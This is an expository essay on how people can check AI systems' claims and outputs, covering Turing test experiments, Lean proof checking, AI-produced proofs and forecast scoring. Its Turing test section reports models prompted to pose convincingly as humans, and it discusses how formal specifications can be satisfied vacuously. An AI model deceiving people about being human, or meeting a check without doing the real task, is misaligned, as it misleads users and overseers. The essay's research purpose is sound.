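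Turing's sample questions for his test ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. In his imagined exchange, the answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. A machine that added instantly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine. Turing therefore accepted that a machine might think, in a very different way from people, and still fail the test. He meant passing to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

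He also forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers play 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. A persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

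In a later replication, 205 online workers had fifteen minutes for each game. The table shows how often the interrogator picked the machine over the person.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | |
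| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

If interrogators judge the machine to be the human 50% of the time, they are doing no better than chance. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Turing's forecast corresponds to a rate of at least 30%, which is a lenient standard. ELIZA came within three points of that rate when the interrogators were online workers.

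### Why passing did not settle the matter

Interrogators in the Turing test rarely tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model that answered every question brilliantly would probably have lost. Benjamin Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

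Demoting the Turing test seems fair, because Turing expected interrogators to ask about chess and arithmetic, but a machine could win without facing such questions. Critics had also objected long before any machine passed. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine with no intelligence could in principle pass by looking up stored replies.

The persona prompt raises another doubt, because the models lost most of their games without it. Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, provide evidence against this. They ran the test in Finnish and asked ChatGPT 5.2 for a suitable persona prompt. The resulting prompt included instructions to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

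Finnish judges were expected to spot the model, but only 17 of their 36 final verdicts were correct. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in only two. They mistook the model for a person because they underestimated its Finnish.

Machines have failed other versions of the test. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested the same small model, with the same humanlike prompt, on two groups. In a two-minute chat with a single partner, 18 of 41 people (44%) recognised the machine. In a five-minute test where people compared the machine with a person and earned a bonus for a correct answer, 22 of 31 (71%) did. Part of the rise may come from the change of format, because the single partner was always a machine, so anyone who judged it human was wrong. Rahimov and colleagues also cite an experiment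 with no time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. More time alone doesn't seem to explain that result, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators still couldn't pick out the newer models after fifteen minutes.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, thinks critics have treated Turing unfairly, for instance by saying that his test encourages deception and that people are too easily fooled. Gonçalves traces most of these criticisms to a later reinterpretation of the test by Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA. Even if Gonçalves is right about Turing's paper, that doesn't change what Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose to ask.

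### Reading too much into fluent text

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it replied "Your boyfriend made you come here?" Some users still thought it understood them, and Weizenbaum later wrote that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its output justifies.

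Many interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human in the Turing test did so because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from AI. Their choice came from a mistaken idea of how a machine would behave, not from being impressed by ELIZA's intelligence, so it isn't evidence of this effect.

People do not overrate machines in every respect. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a survey of 975 people, who rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. On average, they placed the ability of AI systems to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, which seems too low for the better systems. People's survey answers may differ from how they react during a conversation.

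*Position* (2024), a paper about exaggerated claims for AI, draws on psychological research to argue that people explain an opaque system by comparing it to themselves, the example they know best. It argues that AI experts are prone to this too, even though they know the technology.

Fluency is a reasonable guide to whether a person understands a subject, but it can mislead readers about language models. Suppose 90% of people who understand a subject can write a fluent answer about it, but only 30% of those who don't understand it can. A fluent answer then triples the odds that the writer understands. If a model writes fluently 99% of the time whether or not its answer is right, its fluency is no evidence that the answer is right. A reader who still judges the model by its fluency will trust its wrong answers as much as its right ones.

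### Professionals who discount better advice

Professionals can wrongly reject a program's advice. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. Some doctors probably rejected good advice, but others may never have received it, because the researchers used a carefully written prompt when they tested GPT-4 alone, while the doctors asked it whatever they liked.

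An earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) avoids this problem because radiologists saw the program's predictions directly. The predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the scan. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both were based on much the same evidence.

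A simple calculation shows how a professional with a good adviser can do worse than the adviser alone. Suppose a doctor and a program both estimate the width of a tumour, with typical errors of 2 mm and 1 mm, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If their errors are independent and the doctor gives weight w to the program's estimate, the typical error of the combined estimate is

√[4(1 − w)² + w²]

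The best weight is 80%, which brings the error down to 0.89 mm. A doctor who gives the program only 30% weight ends up with an error of 1.43 mm. That is better than working alone but worse than copying the program, and the same is true of any weight below 60%. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the doctor can't improve on the program, so wrongly treating the opinions as independent also increases the error.

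This assumes that the doctor knows how accurate the program is. A doctor who doesn't know has good reason to be cautious, and one who has examined the patient may have information the program lacks. But if doctors never record whether they or the program was right when the two disagreed, they can't learn that they should give the program more weight.

### The dispute over whether human-level AI has arrived

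In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test) and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that machines already have general intelligence. The four, who come from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, had discussed the question over the previous year, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They say this becomes clear once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring human ways of thinking.

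*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply published on 6 February, summarises their case as being that Turing would have been satisfied with today's systems, which can do many of the clever things people do and aren't restricted to one kind of task. The reply disputes some of the details but objects mainly to the question itself. It also points out that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

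The slip matters because the two terms can set very different standards. An ordinary person has general intelligence without being outstanding at anything, but OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform humans at most valuable work. A system that does a wide range of tasks passably well could therefore meet the first standard and fail the second. Models were roughly at that level in Epoch AI's 2026 tests of real work. Much of the dispute could continue even if both sides agreed on every test result.

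In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes an October 2025 agreement that required an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the panel's verdict. Béchard asks how the panel would decide.

A friend of Béchard's thinks machines have already passed the human level, because most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman. They probably would have, but they would also have assumed that a machine able to discuss law and physics fluently could do the many other things that people with that ability could do, such as learn a job over several months. Their verdict would show that today's systems meet the standard people used in 1995, but not whether that standard was a good one.

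### Fixing the standard in advance

Observers can avoid many of these errors by writing down, before they see any results, what the machine must do, which people it must match and when they will judge it.

Segersven and Henttonen counted the Finnish test as a pass if the judges' results did not differ significantly from chance. Under that rule, a small experiment is easier to pass than a large one because it is less likely to detect a real difference. A stricter rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy to lie below, say, 60%. GPT-5's fifteen-minute result meets that standard, since its interval reaches only about 49% if the games are treated as independent. The Finnish result doesn't, because with only 36 verdicts its interval reaches about 64%.

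The choice of participants matters just as much. Under the stricter rule, LLaMa with the persona passes against the online workers in the five-minute games but not against the undergraduates, who may have done better because they could ask each other about campus life.

A fixed date prevents a tester from trying one model after another until something passes. If each of 20 inadequate models has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The date also matters because judges learn what models can do. If Finnish judges found out that models can write colloquially, they would stop treating colloquial writing as a sign of a human, and the same model might fail a year later.

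Observers may still discover that they chose a poor standard, as Hofstadter did with chess. If they wrote down at the start what else they expected a machine that met the standard to be able to do, they can check whether it does those things before they drop the standard. An expert panel on AGI could likewise publish its criteria before any company asks for a verdict.

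## Checking a proof or a certificate

People who disagree about whether a machine is intelligent can still agree that one of its answers is right, if the answer is easy to check. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83, but checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. That check works equally well whether the factors came from a lucky guess or from a machine far better at arithmetic than any person.

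A *certificate* is extra material supplied with an answer to make it quick to check. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits.

Nobody has proved that finding a solution is harder in general than checking one. This open question is the P versus NP problem, which *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) informally describes as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most computer scientists think the answer is no. For factoring and many other problems, the only evidence that finding a solution is hard is that decades of effort have produced no fast method.

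### A random test for matrix products

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a case where the gap between finding and checking is well understood. Each entry of a product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. Suppose a program receives

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and claims that their product is

C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]

The last entry is wrong, since 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. Anyone can redo the multiplication for matrices this small, but for matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

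In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test. The checker picks a list r of random 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, A(Br) always equals Cr. For the false claim above there are four possible choices of r.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
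| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

A random choice therefore catches the error half the time, and the test catches any wrong product, of any size, at least half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Each trial therefore misses the error with probability at most ½, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

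A trial on n-by-n matrices takes at most 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, twenty trials take 60 million, while the ordinary method of multiplying the matrices takes a billion. Until recently, nobody could rule out an undiscovered way to multiply matrices in about n² steps, which would have made checking hardly faster than computing the product. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so the number of steps must grow roughly as n^2.25. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, recalled on his blog the next day that many colleagues had been extremely confident the exponent was 2.

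The one-in-a-million figure depends only on the checker's random choices, so it holds even for a program built to deceive, as long as the program commits to C before the checker picks r.

### Program checking and interactive proofs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker receives a program P, an input x and a number k that sets how confident the user wants to be. It may run P on other inputs as well as x. It has to meet two conditions:

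- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance is therefore evidence that P's answer on x is right, but not that P is reliable on other inputs. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be faster than the program, so that it couldn't solve the problem the same way and repeat the bug. Freivalds's test with k trials meets all these requirements.

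In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a much stronger prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, rather than one network drawn in two ways, and the verifier has no quick way to tell. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names of its points, shows the prover the result, and asks which network it picked. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always answer. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue, so the prover has to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a fast verifier can use an interactive proof to check any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount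 of memory, however long the computer took. AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a weaker judge, borrows from this result. The result requires a precisely stated problem, and the prover may need more computing time than anyone has.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematical proofs are certificates too, but experts may take months to check a long one and still miss a mistake. A *formal proof* is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Until recently, writing one took a lot of work. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and half a million lines. In 2026 an Anthropic system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

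Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. A Lean proof goes through these steps:

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, if possible with definitions from its main library, mathlib, which has more than 100,000 of them.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually as a series of *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "treat these two cases separately".
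3. Lean runs the tactics and builds a *proof term*, one expression that contains every step of the argument.
4. The *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, checks the term against the rules of logic and rejects it if any step breaks them.
5. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the proof used.

The kernel's job is fairly simple because Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying it to a proof of P proves Q. The kernel only has to check that the function is given an object of the type it accepts, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't try to add a number to a name.

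Nobody has to trust the tactics or the author. If a buggy tactic or an AI system produces an invalid proof term, the kernel rejects it. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will provisionally accept it, but *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of course notes, points out that the gap then appears in the list of axioms.

### What a user still has to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had at least one bug that threatened its soundness. Designers reduce the risk by keeping kernels short. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* describes HOL Light, a proof checker whose kernel has fewer than 500 lines, so people can read all of it. A user can also check the proof with a second kernel. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions Nanoda, a checker written in another programming language. A false proof that exploited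 a bug in one kernel would probably fail in the other.

The axioms are a smaller worry in practice. Lean proofs normally use three standard ones. One of them, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection without a rule for choosing it. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that a theory close to Lean's and ordinary set theory can each be translated into the other, if set theory is given some extra axioms. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore also be a problem for most of mathematics. A dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean's Comparator tool guards against this by taking the statement from a file the user trusts and rejecting any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list.

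No kernel can tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for n ≥ 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A careless author might write, for natural numbers a, b, c and n,

if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Its negation is

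there are natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n ≥ 3, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Lean will accept a one-line proof of a statement that looks like a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is valid, but it relies on zero, and Fermat's theorem is only about positive integers.

Anyone who knows Lean would spot that mistake, but larger statements are harder to read. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. To understand the statement, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

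People can also misread what a formal proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might easily have assumed so. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

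The computer scientist William Gasarch also worries more about wrongly coded theorems than about bugs in Lean. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he cites an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the proof in ordinary language. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof. It doesn't put the theorem in doubt if the formal statement is right, because the Lean proof, which the kernel checked, is enough to establish the theorem.

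### The Jacobian counterexample

Some of the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 needed hardly any of this machinery. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible close to any point, and the conjecture said that the map must then be reversible as a whole. Refuting the conjecture requires a map that has a constant non-zero determinant and sends two different points to the same place.

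On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced one, found with help from the model Claude Fable. Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). Writing x, y and z for the three inputs, the three outputs are

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and the first output is

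(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

The other two outputs are just as easy to check. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra, but it is routine.

Tao explains why nobody would expect to find such a map by brute force. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust (or 360 for all three outputs). Checking the map is still easy enough that people posted Lean checks on the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it in Isabelle, a different proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

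### Long proofs in complexity theory

A counterexample can fit on a postcard, but a proof that something is impossible usually can't. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It compares two ways of combining the entries of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix [[a, b], [c, d]], they are

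determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products, and the only difference is that half of the products in the determinant have minus signs. The signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow, explains Anthropic's result that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes at least about

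2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent and taking logarithms to base 2. In a polynomial such as n³ the power is fixed. Here it keeps growing, though slowly. It is 3 when log n is 27, which makes n about 134 million, and reaches 10 only when log n is 1,000.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic said on release that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Aaronson (2026) nevertheless wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would demand. That seems right, because journal referees rarely check every step. OpenAI's proof appeared about four hours later, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), and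 it is also reassuring about the formal statement of the theorem. If the two companies wrote their formal statements separately, both would have had to make a mistake for the announced theorem to be wrong. However, the techniques look similar, so the two proofs are not independent evidence.

Neither proof settles P versus NP. Fortnow explains that circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a problem that is hard for these circuits could still be easy for a laptop. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96%.

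In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of degree d maps a string of bits to a number between 0 and 1, and its value varies appreciably, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence on that value. The conjecture interested them because it implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In 2026 Physical Superintelligence, a startup using an internal Claude model, proved the conjecture and showed that the influence is at least about 1/d⁶.

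Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admits he doesn't yet understand the proof, but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because experts have gone through and understood it. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford had already written their own explanation. Even so, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrongly told a large audience on social media that the proof had ended the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones. The proof doesn't affect, for instance, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, where the data are far from random. No proof checker can prevent this kind of error, because Domingos's claim was never in the formal statement.

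### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. When OpenAI had such a proof in October 2026, it turned to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who spent much of their time on the wording of the theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the usual ones in physics and mathematics.

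Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was "initially a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. A proof checker could have correctly accepted the weaker theorem, but a physicist who read only the announcement would have believed something the proof had not yet established.

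The committee also found that OpenAI's proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on. It concluded that such results should be held back for a short, fixed period so that the people releasing them can explain what the results do and don't establish. But it released the rest of OpenAI's material at once, marked as unassessed, because it thought physicists should discuss such a policy openly before adopting it.

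### Unpublished results in cryptography

Outsiders have less evidence to assess when nobody has published the result. In *Every call* (2026), a post from 27 November, Aaronson reported having specific information that AI companies would soon release a major breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking, but that it would not put any encryption system now in use in imminent danger. Aaronson had no specific information about rumoured breaks that would be dangerous, but took the rumours seriously, partly because many earlier ones about the companies' mathematical results had proved correct.

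A company that could break RSA, a widely used encryption system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, could prove it without revealing its method. It would only need to publish the two factors of a 617-digit number that nobody else can factor, and anyone with a computer could check the answer by multiplying them.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

People objected to machine proofs long before 2026. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They checked these with more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no person could read through the checks.

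The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof is something a mathematician can survey from beginning to end. Mathematicians who accept the four-colour theorem are therefore accepting a kind of experiment, since part of the argument is that a machine ran and gave a certain output. Tymoczko imagined Simon, a brilliant mathematician on Mars who proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then begins to announce results that are too hard for anyone else to follow. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, even if there are better reasons to trust computers than Simon.

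Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. A computer lets them check longer proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that ordinary mathematics already relies on experience. Someone who does a long calculation by hand and trusts the result is assuming that they made no mistakes.

Teller and his fellow critics seem to have the stronger argument about truth, and proof checkers have strengthened their case. Around 2005 Georges Gonthier turned the entire four-colour proof, including the computer's part, into a formal proof. Readers then had to trust only the checker's small kernel, which many other people use and test, instead of a program written for this one problem. Simon's authority wouldn't matter if each announcement came with a formal proof, because the Martians could run the checker themselves. They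 would still be relying on a physical machine, as Tymoczko said, but they could repeat the check on another.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result needed for new work, so mathematicians tend to trust people and journals they know. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous theorems, even though he had heard their authors explain them.

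Tymoczko's worry is more convincing when it is about understanding. In 1985 Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. His adviser then asked for the idea behind it, and Fortnow "had nothing". Years later he wrote a new proof with a colleague and understood the result for the first time. After his first reading he knew the theorem was true and could safely have used it to prove other things, but he didn't know why it was true or where else the method might work.

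Once a formal check has confirmed an AI system's proof, mathematicians can look for an explanation without the risk that months of study will end in the discovery of a mistake. Tao looked for an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample. It has three points with the same image because a cubic polynomial with three different factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, depending on which factor is taken out. Tao could explain most of what seemed miraculous with facts like this one, but still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

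Harder proofs take longer to understand. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent nearly all her time for weeks studying OpenAI's proof of it. She worked with Håstad, Subhash Khot (who posed the conjecture) and others. AI systems may shorten this work, since Fortnow finds Claude better than OpenAI's unreleased model at writing up proofs. But if machines produce theorems faster than people can understand them, mathematicians could accumulate results that they can use but not explain.

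### Questions without certificates

Most questions that people ask a machine have no certificate, often because nobody can state them formally. A doctor who asks whether a drug will help a patient could at best get a proof that it helps in a mathematical model of the disease, and would still need evidence that the model fits the patient. A lawyer can check that a case cited by an AI system exists and contains the quoted words, but this doesn't show that the system's advice is good.

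Software lies in between. A programmer can prove that code meets a formal specification, but the specification can go wrong in the same way as the statement of Fermat's theorem. For example, a sorting program that discards its input and returns an empty list provably meets the specification "the output is in ascending order." Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input completes the specification for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a program that should be helpful to its users.

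Even a precise question may have no certificate of a practical size. A school timetable that works can be checked by reading it, but if no timetable is possible, there may be no short way to show that. In chess, a claim that a move forces checkmate in three is easy to check by going through the opponent's replies. Checking in the same way that AlphaGo's move 37 was the best move on the board would mean going through the possible continuations to the end of the game, and there are far too many for any computer. Shamir's theorem doesn't help, because the prover would first have to solve the position completely, which AlphaGo never did.

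## Checking answers against later events

An *outcome check* scores an answer against what later happens. The forecaster records a prediction, and the checker waits for the event and then compares the two using a rule fixed in advance. For example, nobody can prove today that it will rain in London tomorrow, but anyone in London will know by tomorrow night. The checker doesn't have to understand the prediction or forecast well, so the method works however much more capable the system is than the checker.

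Testers sometimes ask a language model about past events so they don't have to wait for the outcome. They then have to rule out that the outcome was in the model's training data or search results. A prediction recorded before the event avoids this problem.

### The Brier score

A single event rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that should happen three times in ten. Checkers therefore average over many forecasts, most often with the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. With pᵢ for the forecast probability, and oᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

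Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a system gives chances of rain of 70%, 20% and 90% for three days, and it rains only on the first. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, so its score is their average, 0.31. Its confident mistake on the third day makes this worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every day.

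The squaring also makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Forecasters can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if they report what they believe. A simpler rule that averages the absolute difference between p and o lacks this property. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%.

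| Reported chance | Brier score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a forecaster does best by pretending to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no forecaster can expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs.

Forecasts can be *calibrated*, meaning that events called 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who answers 30% every day is calibrated but never helps anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Forecasters therefore often report a *skill score*, the percentage by which a system's Brier score improves on that of a reference forecast.

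Checking answers against later events works only if people can observe the outcome, it arrives while the answer still matters, and there are enough outcomes to average out luck. The prediction must also not affect the outcome. If a hospital program warns of a heart attack and doctors prevent it, a checker who ignores the treatment will count the warning as a false alarm. A prediction that a bank will fail can make itself come true, because customers who believe it may withdraw their money.

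### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting meets these conditions better than almost anything else. Thousands of stations report every day, and no forecast has ever changed the rain.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model, which uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop, alongside an AI model that learned from records of past weather. Each has a version that makes a single forecast and one that makes an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 15 of 50 forecasts in an ensemble show rain, the chance of rain is about 30%.

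ECMWF put the single AI model into service in February 2025 and the AI ensemble in July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AI versions do better on most variables, with errors typically 5% to 15% smaller in the medium range. For rain, they give half a day to a day of extra notice. The AI model also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser than the physical model's (31 km against 9 km), and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physical model indispensable for fine detail.

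These comparisons depend on what the checker treats as the actual weather. Stations and balloons cover only part of the globe, so forecasters often use an *analysis*, a reconstruction of the whole atmosphere that combines observations with a model. ECMWF found that its AI ensemble could look worse than its physical ensemble at short range when scored against the physical model's own analysis. The deficit disappeared when ECMWF scored against stations and balloons instead, except for temperatures high in the atmosphere. There, a smaller deficit remained against balloon data, so the AI ensemble did seem to be worse.

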